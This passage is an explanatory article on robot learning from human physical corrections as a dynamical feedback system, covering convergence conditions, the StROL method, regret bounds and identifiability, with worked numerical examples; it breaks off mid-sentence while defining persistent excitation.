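# Robot learning from people as a feedback system: convergence, robustness and safety

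## How a robot's learning rule becomes a dynamical system

Robots that work near people often learn from them on the job. A robot arm changes how it carries a cup after someone pushes it, or a car revises its guess about whether an oncoming driver means to turn. Each robot holds an estimate of something about the person. A formula called the learning rule combines that estimate with what the person has just done and returns a new estimate. Because each new estimate is used to compute the next one, the learning process is a dynamical system, meaning a system whose next state follows from its present state and its inputs. Control engineers have long studied where such systems settle, how fast they settle, and what disrupts them. Roboticists now ask the same questions about robot learning.

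### One push

*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023), a paper on robots that can learn from clumsy teachers, gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup across a table. The arm's path runs too close to a pitcher of water, and a person nearby pushes the arm away from the pitcher.

When a person pushes a robot arm, a conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path once the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argued that people usually push because the plan is wrong, so the push is evidence about what the plan should have been. Their robot scores a path by adding up certain features along it, such as clearance from the pitcher, multiplying each total by a weight, and summing the results. It picks the path with the highest score. The robot's weights, θ, are its estimate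 of the weights the person has in mind, the true value θ*, which the robot never observes.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose clearance is the only feature and its weight starts at 0.2. When a person pushes the arm, the robot uses the measured force to bend its planned path, keeping the start and goal fixed and moving neighbouring points together. The bent path is its guess at what the person would have preferred. Total clearance is 3 along the original path and 7 along the bent one. The robot multiplies the difference by a learning rate of 0.05 and adds the result to the weight: 0.2 + 0.05 × (7 − 3) = 0.4. It then replans with the new weight, and the arm stays further from the pitcher for the rest of the task without another push. If the feature counts clearance from every pitcher on the table, the new path also swings wider around pitchers that the person never pushed the arm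 away from.

### Two equations and a joint state

Two equations describe the scene. One is for physical motion and the other for learning:

x' = f(x, u_H, u_R)

θ' = θ + α g(x, u_H, u_R, θ)

Here x is the physical state, such as the joint positions of the arm or the positions of a car and a pedestrian. The human's action is u_H, the robot's is u_R, and a prime marks the value one timestep later. The learning rate is α, and g turns the human's action into a direction of change. Mehta and colleagues leave the choice of g to the designer and require only that it depend on u_H.

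A common rule compares x_H, the next state that the push and the robot produce together, with x_R, the next state the robot would have reached alone. The rule changes θ in the direction that most raises the reward of x_H relative to that of x_R. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, g is the features at x_H minus the features at x_R, the same subtraction as 7 − 3 above.

In that case θ no longer appears in g. If nobody pushes the arm, x_H equals x_R, g is zero, and the estimate stays where it is, however wrong it may be. The person moves the estimate towards the true value θ* by pushing when the arm passes too close and stopping once the path looks right. Convergence therefore depends on both the rule and the person, and a proof of it has to include some description of the person.

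In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) combine the two equations into one system with the joint state z = (x, θ). A single human action enters both equations, since a push moves the arm and also changes the estimate θ. In the cup example, the estimate also affects the arm's motion, because the robot uses θ to plan u_R. Bajcsy and colleagues call the human data the "control" of this system, in the technical sense of an input that drives it, and they warn against reading the term as the robot controlling the person.

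Some robots keep probabilities in place of a single best guess. Suppose there are two hypotheses, that the person cares about the pitcher or does not, and let b be the probability of "cares". Bayes' rule gives

b' = P(u_H | x, cares) · b / Z

where Z makes the two probabilities add up to one. Start at b = 0.5, and let the push have probability 0.8 from someone who cares and 0.2 from someone who does not. One push takes b to 0.8, and a second takes it to 0.94. As before, an old estimate and a human input go in and a new estimate comes out. The match with the learning equation becomes exact if the robot stores the log-odds, ln(b / (1 − b)). Each push then adds ln(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39, so α is 1 and g is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One peculiarity of beliefs matters later on: b = 0 stays at 0 whatever the person does, so a robot that has completely ruled out a hypothesis cannot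 learn it back.

The weight update can also be derived from the belief update by approximation. Losey and colleagues start with a full belief over θ and simplify it until the robot can compute updates fast enough while its arm is moving. Their robot plans as though the person's aim will be clear at the next timestep, keeps only the most probable θ, and compares whole paths instead of single actions. These simplifications produce the rule from the pitcher example.

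### The control terms, on one variable

The weight on clearance alone illustrates most of the vocabulary. Let θ* = 1, and suppose the person pushes in proportion to how far off the robot is, so that g = k(θ* − θ). Each step then multiplies the gap θ* − θ by 1 − c, where c = αk.

An *equilibrium* is a state at which the system stays once it is there. Here that is θ = 1, where the gap is zero and the person has no reason to push. Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a summary of a control textbook chapter, defines an equilibrium as *stable* if a system that starts near it stays near it, and *asymptotically stable* if the system also converges to it. With c = 0.5 the gap halves at every step, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. With c = 2 an estimate that starts 0.1 too low is next 0.1 too high, then 0.1 too low again, and so on indefinitely. The equilibrium is stable, but the robot never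 learns the value. With c = 2.5 each error is 1.5 times as large as the last, so the equilibrium is unstable. Mehta and colleagues describe this kind of problem in a tabletop task, where a person who overcorrects the arm makes it alternate between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

Convergence alone does not make an equilibrium stable. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the example of a point that always moves around a circle in the same direction and slows to a halt at a single spot. Every starting position leads to that spot, but a point that starts just past it has to go all the way round first. This matters for a robot because it acts on its estimate at every timestep. If its learning rule reaches the right answer by a long detour, the robot acts on wrong estimates along the way.

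A *Lyapunov function* is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. If it decreases at every step taken away from the equilibrium point, the system approaches the equilibrium, and this can be shown without working out the system's path. For the weight, one such function is V = (θ* − θ)². Starting from θ = 0.2 with c = 0.5, V falls from 0.64 to 0.16 to 0.04. In general, each step changes V by ((1 − c)² − 1)(θ* − θ)², which is negative away from the equilibrium exactly when c is between 0 and 2. Dahleh and colleagues set their students the same calculation for gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function by small downhill steps, and ask how large the step can be. The same mathematics applies whether the state is the angle of a pendulum or a number in a robot's memory.

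The *reachable set* contains every state a system can get to from a given start under the allowed inputs. If the person's pushes no longer have to be proportional, but can shift the weight by at most 0.1 per step in either direction, five steps can take the weight from 0.2 to anywhere between −0.3 and 0.7. The weight can first reach 1 at the eighth step, so no teacher can get the lesson across sooner. Bajcsy and colleagues use this kind of calculation to find the time-to-learn of actual learning rules.

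The *failure set* contains the physical states that count as unsafe, such as all positions with the cup less than 5 cm from the pitcher. If the cup starts 12 cm away and can move up to 2 cm per timestep, it can be 6 to 18 cm away after three steps and 4 to 20 cm away after four, so a failure is possible from the fourth step on. The cup's distance doesn't show whether the robot's estimate is accurate, because the estimate can be badly wrong at a safe distance or correct just before a collision. Safety analysis for a robot that learns as it moves therefore needs the joint state, which includes both the physical state and the estimate.

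### Three loops that share a vocabulary

People say that a robot's learning is "stable" and mean different things by it.

In the *learning loop*, the state is the robot's estimate θ, and human data drives it. The pitcher example is one such loop. The question is whether θ approaches θ*.

In the *motion loop*, learning has finished and the robot runs a fixed policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. The state that matters is physical. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) describes an arm taught to play a simple form of air hockey by behaviour cloning, training the policy to copy demonstrated actions. A puck that arrives at an unfamiliar angle can lead to a slightly wrong move, which puts the arm in a still less familiar situation and makes the next move worse. The growing error is the distance between the current situation and the demonstrated ones. The paper also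 uses θ for the weights of the policy's neural network, but those weights do not change during play.

The *human loop* is the person reacting to the robot. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had 20 people use a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's action and on a hidden action of the machine, which was descending the gradient of a different cost function. The experimenters tried seven adaptation rates for the machine and changed nothing else. At the slowest, the pairs settled near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its action alone. At the fastest, they settled near the equilibrium of a game in which the person leads and the machine follows, and the person did better there. If both sides had simply followed their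 gradients, the rate would not have affected where they settled. Each player controlled only one number and no robot was involved, but the result is evidence against any analysis that treats the person as a fixed source of data.

The human loop, in which teachers adapt to the robot's behavior, can run without the learning loop. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot learned nothing, but its scripted gaze and movements looked like learning, and the teachers altered their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing in response.

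### Why stable parts can make an unstable whole

Suppose that the cup's position error would halve at every step if the estimate were right, and that the estimate's error would halve at every step if the cup were on course. Now couple them. A wrong weight puts the cup in the wrong place, and from there the robot misreads the person's push. Let each error pass on 0.6 of itself to the other:

new position error = 0.5 × position error + 0.6 × estimate error

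new estimate error = 0.5 × estimate error + 0.6 × position error

If both errors start at 0.1, they grow by a tenth at each step, to 0.11 and then 0.121, though each would die out alone. *Stable-BC* has the same structure, with one matrix block for the robot, one for its surroundings, and two for their effects on each other. Making the robot's block stable limits the robot's error only while the error in the surroundings stays bounded, and Mehta and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the whole system is stable without a model of the surroundings.

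Delay can also make learning unstable. With the proportional teacher at c = 1.2, well inside the safe range, a gap of 1 goes to −0.2, then 0.04, and is soon negligible. If the person instead reacts to the gap from one timestep earlier, the gap oscillates with successive peaks of 1, −1.4, 1.9 and −2.6. The learning rule and the strength of the pushes are the same, but the one-step delay has lowered the limit on c from 2 to 1.

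*Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes a similar case in which an ordinary controller becomes unstable when an actuator adds lag, even though the control law is unchanged. The closest precedent with a human in the loop comes from aviation. In *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (2020), the onboard adaptive controller passes its Lyapunov test, but the vehicle's state can still grow without bound because the controller follows the pilot's commands, which may themselves be growing. The analysis has to be repeated with the pilot included as a linear model with a reaction delay. *Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions*, by Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, derives a stability limit for such systems that depends on the parameters of both the human model and the controller. The numbers will not carry over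 from a pilot following a target to a teacher correcting a robot arm, but a test of the learning rule alone could miss the same kind of failure.

### From autopilots to "learning as control"

The idea of an adjustable parameter with its own dynamics comes from adaptive control, the branch of engineering that tunes controllers while they run. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace it to the 1950s, when designers wanted autopilots that could cope with a wide range of flying conditions. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule. An inner feedback loop controls the aircraft, while an outer loop adjusts the controller's parameter to reduce the difference between the actual and desired responses. This is the learning equation above, except that instruments supply the correction instead of a person.

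The MIT rule could go unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. In the mid-1960s engineers instead derived the adjustment rule from a Lyapunov function. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) credits Butchart and Shackcloth with the first such design and Parks with generalising it. By 1982 Rohrs and colleagues had shown that neither the gradient rules nor the Lyapunov-based ones were robust to bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. The repairs of the following years either required sufficiently varied command signals or modified the rule. The 1960s proofs were correct, but they assumed systems without these disturbances and unmodelled dynamics, and a convergence proof for a robot learner may have the same limitation.

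In robotics, Losey and colleagues had already treated a person's pushes as observations of a hidden part of a dynamical system. Bajcsy and colleagues then treated the robot's estimate of that hidden part as the state and analyzed which values it could reach. Other researchers had proposed learning rules and checked afterwards whether they were stable. *StROL* instead starts from the stability condition and modifies the learning rule so that it meets the condition for more human inputs.

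In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (2025), Losey gave the programme its broadest form, "learning as control". The robot's policy is the state, the learning rule is the dynamics, and the human's teaching is the input, which can be a demonstration, correction, ranking, sketch, video or sentence. The equilibrium should be the set of policies that the person is trying to teach. Losey complains that designers of neural-network policies work by trial and error and often cannot explain why a change helped. He also separates error in the parameters, which belongs to the learning loop, from error in the physical state, which belongs to the motion loop.

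The framing is more general than the proofs. Losey describes a whole space of good policies, but his convergence condition measures the distance to a single θ*. That distance is meaningful with four weights on four features. But a neural network can produce the same behaviour with many different weights, so its weights can move away from any particular θ* while its behaviour improves.

### What the view takes for granted

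Calculating reachable sets requires a state with few variables. In the traffic example of Bajcsy and colleagues, the joint state has four: the other car's two position coordinates, its heading, and one probability. A table with 50 values for each variable has about six million entries. A seven-joint arm with positions, velocities and four weights has 18 variables, and the same table would need more than 10³⁰ entries. Bajcsy and colleagues limit themselves to low-dimensional estimates and look to approximate methods for anything larger. A Lyapunov argument needs no such table, since it only requires showing that the distance shrinks at each step.

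The analyst also has to know the learning rule, and the rule can use only the current estimate from the past. The pushing rule meets this condition because its estimate is a running sum of all corrections so far, so the robot can add the latest correction and discard the earlier ones. A learner that retrains on every stored demonstration meets it only if the state includes the stored data. *StROL* also assumes that the robot knows the physical dynamics f.

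The analyst must then describe what the person might do. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the established methods for learning from corrections all assume that the person gives feedback by displacing the robot. They cannot interpret the same wish when the person moves the pitcher out of the way instead of pushing the arm. Even among actions that the robot can interpret, the analyst must decide which to allow. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that allowing every action gives very pessimistic answers, because the imagined person may drop any real goal and act purely to mislead. In their worst-case traffic calculation, they allowed only actions with a probability of at least 0.27 under their driver model. The calculated worst case need not hold for a driver who takes a less probable action.

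## When human corrections bring the robot's estimate to the right value

A robot's estimate of a single weight converges to the true value if the person always pushes in proportion to the remaining error, and not too hard. But most robots have several weights to learn, and a person who pushes the arm away from the pitcher may also lift the cup by accident. Mehta and colleagues worked out which human actions bring the weights closer overall to their true values, and used that result to build StROL.

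### The condition on a single push

Let e = θ* − θ be the error in the estimate, now a list of numbers with one entry per weight. The Lyapunov function is its squared length, V = ‖e‖², which is the sum of the squared entries. The learning rule adds αg to the estimate and so takes αg away from the error:

e' = e − αg

Squaring the length of both sides gives the next value of V:

‖e'‖² = ‖e‖² − 2α e·g + α²‖g‖²

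The dot product e·g multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is positive when the update points within 90 degrees of the true value. The error shrinks exactly when

α²‖g‖² − 2α e·g < 0

The first term is a penalty that grows with the square of the update's length. The second is the benefit of moving in a helpful direction, and it grows in proportion to the length. A long enough update therefore makes the estimate worse, even if its direction is helpful.

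Suppose the robot has one weight on clearance from the pitcher and one on the cup's height above the table. The person's true weights are 0.9 and −0.5, where the negative weight means the cup should stay low. The robot's estimates are 0.1 and −0.3, so e = (0.8, −0.2). The person pushes the arm away from the pitcher and accidentally raises it, which adds 1 to the path's total clearance and 0.5 to its total height, so g = (1, 0.5). With α = 0.5, the benefit is 0.70 and the penalty is 0.31, and the squared error falls from 0.68 to 0.29. The new estimate is (0.6, −0.05). The error in the clearance weight shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3, while the error in the height weight grows from 0.2 to 0.45. The condition allows this because it applies only to the total error.

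If the person pushes four times as hard in the same direction, g = (4, 2). The benefit is four times as large, at 2.8, but the penalty is sixteen times as large, at 5, so the squared error rises to 2.88. With an estimate of (2.1, 0.7), the robot stays much farther from the pitcher than the person wants and favors carrying the cup high.

The limit on push strength also falls as the robot learns. At the start, any push in this direction up to 2.24 times as strong as the gentle one reduces the error. After the gentle push, the limit is about a quarter of that push's strength, so repeating it raises the squared error from 0.29 to 0.53. People have to push more gently as the robot improves, although they cannot see its weights.

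### Why real improvements point the right way

Losey and colleagues derived the usual rule, in which g is the difference in features between the corrected path and the robot's own, from a probability model of the person. They assumed that people prefer paths with a high true reward but also dislike effort, so that a corrected path is less probable the further it lies from the robot's. To turn this into a probability they had to divide by a total over every possible path, which they approximated from the paths close to the robot's own. They then gave θ a bell-shaped prior centred on the starting weights θ⁰, with variance α. The most probable θ is the one that maximises

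Σ θ·g − ‖θ − θ⁰‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over all corrections so far. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ⁰ + α Σ g, which is the familiar update. The learning rate α turns out to be the variance of the prior, so a robot that is less sure of its starting weights takes longer steps.

For this rule, half of the convergence condition comes almost free. Split the dot product into two parts:

e·g = θ*·g − θ·g

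The term θ*·g is how much the correction improves the path by the person's weights. The term θ·g is the improvement by the robot's weights, and it can't be positive because the robot already chose the path that those weights score highest. So the difference between the two terms, e·g, is positive for every correction that improves the path by the person's weights. In the example, the terms are 0.65 and −0.05, so e·g is 0.70.

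A small enough learning rate will then always reduce the error, but how small it must be depends on the push, and no fixed rate works for every push. The overshooting push made the estimate worse even though it also improved the path, by 2.6 when scored with the person's true weights. The argument further assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the robot knows and that the robot's planner finds the best path.

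Losey and colleagues tested the rule with ten participants, who pushed a robot arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, carried it too high, or passed it over a laptop. The arm had one weight to learn in each task. The participants also used a conventional arm that learned nothing from pushes. With the learning arm, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got paths closer to the intended one (p < 0.0001 for each). They rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the conventional arm, but found it no more predictable.

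In a further study with 12 people, both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting. People who pushed the arm down towards the table tended to tilt the cup as well, and the robot learned from the tilt. Its weights moved away from the true ones for part of the task, and participants reported pushing again just to undo what the robot had learned from earlier pushes. Such reversals were rarer when the robot changed only one weight per push.

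### The robot has to be left alone once it is right

When θ equals θ*, the error is zero and so is the benefit term. Only the penalty α²‖g‖² remains, so any push that changes the features moves the estimate away from θ*. The true value is therefore an equilibrium only if people stop correcting the robot once its estimate is correct. A smaller learning rate reduces the error that each unnecessary push adds but does not eliminate it.

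People sometimes correct a robot that would have succeeded without help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm through 64 trials of placing coloured shapes in matching holes. The experimenters told participants that the arm was learning from them, though it followed a script. It was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the other half. People corrected the more reliable arm in 9.8% of the trials it would have completed by itself, and the less reliable arm in 2.0%. They also failed to correct 11.3% of the less reliable arm's coming mistakes, compared with 2.8% of the more reliable arm's.

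Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their explanation is that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the slightest sign of trouble, but give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. If the same person behaves this way as a robot improves, needless pushes will become more common as the estimate nears the true value. The study didn't test whether this happens, because each participant saw only one level of competence.

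Wang and colleagues regard a missed correction as worse than a needless one, because a needless push still ends at the right hole, whereas the robot can interpret silence as approval. The trade-off differs under the pushing rule, where silence leaves the estimate unchanged, so the robot fails to learn but keeps what it has already learned. A needless push changes the path's features and shifts the weights, even if the cup ends up where it should.

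### Training a correction to the rule

Rather than ask people to push more carefully, StROL changes what a careless push does. It keeps the designer's rule g and adds a correction term ĝ, which a neural network computes from the physical state, the two actions and the current estimate:

g̃ = g + ĝ

The network learns ĝ offline, before the robot interacts with anyone. The designer supplies a probability distribution over what people are likely to want (the prior) and a model of how they push. The training program draws a true value θ* from the prior, along with a physical state and a current estimate. It finds the action that would bring the estimate closest to θ* under the original rule, then adds random noise and, if the designer chooses, a constant bias. It then adjusts the network to minimize the sum of α²‖g̃‖² − 2α e·g̃ over many such cases. This expression is the left side of the convergence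 condition, and the program can calculate it because it drew θ* itself.

Even with the noise, the simulated teacher is an optimistic model of a human teacher. It starts from the best possible action given the robot's learning rule and estimate, neither of which a real person can see.

The quantity in the training sum, α²‖g̃‖² − 2α e·g̃, equals ‖e − αg̃‖² − ‖e‖². The network has no influence on ‖e‖², so training minimises the average squared error that remains after the update. The mean minimises average squared error, so given enough data and no other restriction, the network would move the estimate to the average of all the true values that could have prompted this push in training.

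In one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, a robot carries a cup near a laptop. People want it either to avoid the laptop (θ* = −1) or to go straight to the goal (θ* = +1). Under the original rule, nearly identical pushes can move the estimate in opposite directions, and each moves it only a little. After training, pushes in one broad range of directions move the estimate towards −1, and those in the opposite range towards +1.

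Mehta and colleagues also restrict the network's output so that ‖ĝ‖ never exceeds ‖g‖, which makes the correction term zero when nobody pushes. With a single weight, the correction can cancel a push or double it but cannot reverse it. The limit still allows large corrections. In the overshoot example, ĝ = (−2.4, −2.4) has length 3.4, within the 4.5 that g allows, and it changes the harmful update (4, 2) to (1.6, −0.4), which moves the estimate exactly to the true weights. The network can produce that correction only if its training data made those weights likely to be what someone who pushes this way wants.

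VT-Collab, the Virginia Tech laboratory that published the code, reports training times of 10 to 105 minutes on an eight-core computer without a graphics processor. In the experiments with people, the robot took about two to four seconds to update after each correction, and the methods used for comparison took about as long.

### Simulated drivers and teachers

Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with four other rules: the plain gradient rule, a rule that changed a single weight per action, a rule that ignored actions that none of the robot's hypotheses could explain, and the trained network alone, without the designer's rule g. The idea for the third comes from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020).

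In the driving simulation, a robot car on a two-lane road watched the car behind it and estimated what that car's driver cared about. The prior included two kinds of driver: those who would change lanes and pass, and those who would stay behind at a safe distance. The measure was the length of the error, ‖θ* − θ‖, across 250 simulated drivers. In the arm simulation, 100 simulated teachers corrected an arm for five timesteps to send it to a plate and away from a cup, or the reverse. The measure was regret, which is how much less reward the robot's final path earns than the best path under the teacher's true weights.

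In the training data, noise was 10% of the largest action for the drivers and 25% for the arm's teachers, and there was no bias. In the table, "heavy" means 50% noise and 50% bias, and "other wishes" means that the teachers' true values came from a uniform distribution instead of the two-peaked prior.

| Rule | Driving error, as trained | Driving error, heavy | Arm regret, as trained | Arm regret, heavy | Arm regret, other wishes |
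|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| One weight at a time | 0.51 | 1.18 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Ignore unexplained actions | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Network alone | 0.48 | 1.18 | 3.69 | 3.25 | 1.12 |
| StROL | 0.31 | 1.09 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

StROL beat every other rule in both settings when people behaved as the training data assumed (p < 0.05). Under heavy noise and bias, it kept its lead with the arm, but with the drivers its error was not significantly different from that of the plain gradient rule (p = 0.051) or two other rules.

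A wrong prior removed StROL's advantage in both settings. For the arm, the difference between StROL's 0.12 and the 0.17 or 0.18 of the three established rules could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30 to 0.40). Mehta and colleagues report the same pattern for the drivers. VT-Collab's own table lists an error of 0.10 for StROL in the driver test, against about 1 for the other rules, but this contradicts the published account and is probably a misprint.

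Mehta and colleagues conclude that StROL needs a good prior or a good model of how people push, but doesn't need both. The arm results support this conclusion. In an additional arm simulation, the designer had no useful prior but knew that people's pushes were biased by 25%, and StROL again had the lowest regret. The driving results contradict the conclusion, because an accurate prior didn't make up for an inaccurate model of the drivers' noise and bias.

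### Twelve people and a real arm

Mehta and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm how to carry a cup past a pitcher to a plate. In one task, participants had to keep the cup low and away from the pitcher. Another task added the cup's angle. In the last, they had to move the cup away from everything while keeping it upright, a preference that the training prior did not include. In each trial, the arm started with random weights and first showed the ideal path so that participants knew what to teach.

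Average regret was 1.03 with StROL, 2.42 with the rule that ignores unexplained actions, and 4.90 with the rule that updates one weight at a time. People spent 1.4 seconds correcting the arm with StROL, compared with 2.2 and 2.5 seconds with the other two rules. The choice of rule significantly affected regret (F(1.33, 14.65) = 9.1) and correction time (F(2, 22) = 5.6), and StROL was better than each of the other rules on both measures (p < 0.05). Participants also found StROL more intuitive to teach. Some people using the other two rules gave up after a few pushes and left the arm with high regret, so correction time alone can be misleading.

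The result is encouraging for a network trained only on simulated people. But the study didn't compare StROL with the plain gradient rule it modifies, so it doesn't measure how much the correction term helped real teachers. The reported averages also pool the three tasks, so they don't show how StROL did on the task where the person's wish fell outside its prior, the case where the simulations give the most reason for doubt.

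### What a falling error does not prove

Mehta and colleagues call their condition sufficient for global asymptotic stability, meaning that the estimate converges to θ* from any start. However, shrinking the gap between the estimate and θ* at every step does not guarantee convergence. For example, suppose the robot is learning a single weight, the gap starts at 1, and the teacher gets tired. The first push reduces the gap by 0.25, and each later push reduces it by half as much as the one before. Every push satisfies the condition, but the gap never falls below 0.5.

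Lyapunov's theorem rules out the estimate stalling short of the right value when the next estimate depends continuously on the current one and on nothing else, because the same gap then always produces the same decrease. A person's pushes also depend on fatigue, attention and patience, so a proof of convergence must assume a minimum rate of progress. For example, if each correction removes at least 5% of V, the measure of the gap, less than a tenth of V remains after 45 corrections. The arm simulation ran for five timesteps, which can show that a rule learns quickly but not where its estimate would end up.

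The term "basin of attraction" can add to the confusion because in control theory it normally means the set of starting states from which a system goes to its equilibrium. Mehta and colleagues use it for the set of human actions that satisfy the condition at the present state and estimate. An action in this set brings the estimate closer to the right value for one update. The set changes with every update, so the same action may soon fall outside it, as the repeated push did above.

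A robot also cannot check the condition while it works, because it has α and g but not θ*, and therefore cannot compute e. This means it cannot use the condition to detect when a real person's push is about to make the estimate worse. A designer can still apply the condition to imagined people whose wishes are known.

Even for the imagined people, a low training sum does not mean that every action meets the condition. In the laptop example, suppose the estimate is 0 and nine in ten people who push in a certain way want +1, while the tenth wants −1. The average wish is 0.8, so an unrestricted network moves the estimate there. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.04 for the majority but rises from 1 to 3.24 for the minority. The average error falls to 0.36, which counts as a success in training, although the estimate gets worse for the people whose wishes are rare among those who push as they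 do.

The limit on ĝ gives people with unusual wishes some protection. Suppose such a person makes a perfect push, one for which αg equals e. The only error left after the update is what the network's correction term added, and its length is at most α‖g‖, the length of the error before the push. The correction term can therefore cancel the benefit of a perfect push, but it can't leave the estimate further from the truth than it was.

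That protection disappears if the designer gives the network more weight. In *Robot See, Robot Do*, Mehta (2025) multiplied ĝ by a factor λ and tested values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the simulated arm. When the prior was right, any λ above zero worked about equally well. When the prior was wrong, StROL matched the established rules up to λ = 1 but did significantly worse than them at λ = 10. A strong correction term holds the estimate near the wishes the designer expected, so people with other wishes cannot teach them to the robot. Mehta and colleagues recommend a small weight where the prior or the model of the person is unreliable. They also suggest that the robot could estimate how skilled its teacher is and give the network less weight when the teacher is good, but they have not built this.

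### A guarantee about behaviour instead of weights

Distance to θ* can be a poor measure of success even when there are only a few weights. If the reward is a weighted sum, doubling every weight leaves the best path unchanged, so a robot can behave perfectly while V is large. Losey and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the weight on path length, which sets the scale for the other weights.

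We can also get around the problem by bounding regret. The pushing rule is nearly identical to the preference perceptron, Shivaswamy and Joachims's algorithm for learning from people who improve on a computer's suggestion without giving the best answer. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) bounds the algorithm's average regret, and the proof is short. The weights all start at zero, α = 1, and R is the greatest possible Euclidean length of a path's feature list.

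Each correction changes the squared length of the estimate by 2θ·g + ‖g‖². The first part is never positive, because the robot had already chosen its own favourite path, and the second is at most 4R². After T corrections, the estimate is therefore no longer than 2R√T. Meanwhile θ*·θ grows with each correction by exactly θ*·g, the true improvement. Since a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, all the true improvements together come to at most 2R‖θ*‖√T. If each correction captures at least a share κ of the improvement that was available, then

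average regret ≤ 2R‖θ*‖ / (κ√T)

The bound doesn't require any correction to bring the weights closer to θ*, or the robot to know θ* or κ. But halving the bound takes four times as many corrections, so it guarantees little for an arm that someone corrects five times. It also applies only to the average over all rounds, so the robot may still behave badly in some of them. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same worst-case rate for this rule from a more general method.

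*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) extends the bound to robot arms and relaxes the condition on people's corrections, which need to capture the share κ only on average. If bias makes the corrections fall short, the bound gains a term for the average shortfall. That term does not vanish if the bias persists, however long the person teaches.

### Later work on corrections

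Later researchers on corrections have mostly questioned what a correction means, not StROL's stability condition. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* lists StROL among the methods that make learning more robust to poor feedback, but does not test it. The paper's objection applies to all of these methods. A person who drags an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the robot can learn the wrong one of these and still fit the correction. A more stable update does not remove that ambiguity. StROL uses its prior to resolve it, which helps only if the prior is right.

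Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a real robot arm. Wang assumed only that each correction was better than the motion it replaced. Wang also used the moments before the person stepped in, assuming that the person judged the robot's motion to be getting steadily worse. Wang used these comparisons to train functions that score the robot's behaviour, and tested how well they identified where the person wanted the object to go.

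Small neural networks inferred the goal much more accurately than weighted sums of features, the form that the pushing rule assumes. When the corrected and original motions were compared moment by moment, the mismatch between the inferred and true goals was 1.57 for the weighted sum and 0.07 for the network, where zero is a perfect match. The features described motion towards a goal, so the gap may be smaller for wishes such as keeping a cup low. Wang has yet to use the learned scores to control a robot. But if weighted sums often fit people's wishes poorly, a single θ* may not exist, and an estimate could converge without capturing what the person wants.

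## What the human data must contain for learning to succeed

A stable learning rule can settle on the wrong weights, even when a true value θ* exists and every push brings the estimate closer to it. The person's corrections may vary too little, several sets of weights may explain everything the person does, or the person may want something that none of the robot's features describes. More varied corrections fix only the first problem, so it helps to know which one a robot has.

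### Two weights that always change together

Suppose a laptop stands right beside the pitcher, so pushing the cup one unit further from the pitcher also moves it one unit further from the laptop. The robot has one weight for distance from the pitcher and one for distance from the laptop. The person cares only about the pitcher, so the true weights are θ* = (1, 0), and the robot's estimate starts at (0, 0).

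Let φ be the change in features that a push of unit strength produces, here (1, 1). The person again pushes in proportion to how wrong the robot is. The strength of the push is φ·e, the difference between what a unit push is worth by the person's weights and by the robot's. The update is then

g = φ (φ·e)

With α = 0.25, the first push moves the estimate to (0.25, 0.25), the second moves it to (0.375, 0.375), and later pushes bring it closer to (0.5, 0.5). Each push halves the error in the sum of the weights but leaves the error in their difference at 1. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.63 to 0.53, so every push satisfies the condition that Mehta and colleagues derived, but the squared error never falls below 0.5.

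At (0.5, 0.5) the robot's path is right and the person stops pushing. The same is true of any two weights that add up to 1, so this system has a line of equilibria, only one of which is θ*. The mistake shows when someone moves the laptop across the table, because the robot then avoids the laptop as carefully as the pitcher and may pass too close to the pitcher to do so.

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, found a similar result when they simulated the pushing rule on a pendulum with four weights to learn. With the two larger of the three push sizes they tried, the weights settled on values other than θ*, although the pendulum's motion came to match the desired one. They conjecture that the wrong weights and the true ones produce the same motion.

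### Persistent excitation

Control engineers call the missing property *persistent excitation*. It requires a window length N and a positive number ε such that, for every starting time t,

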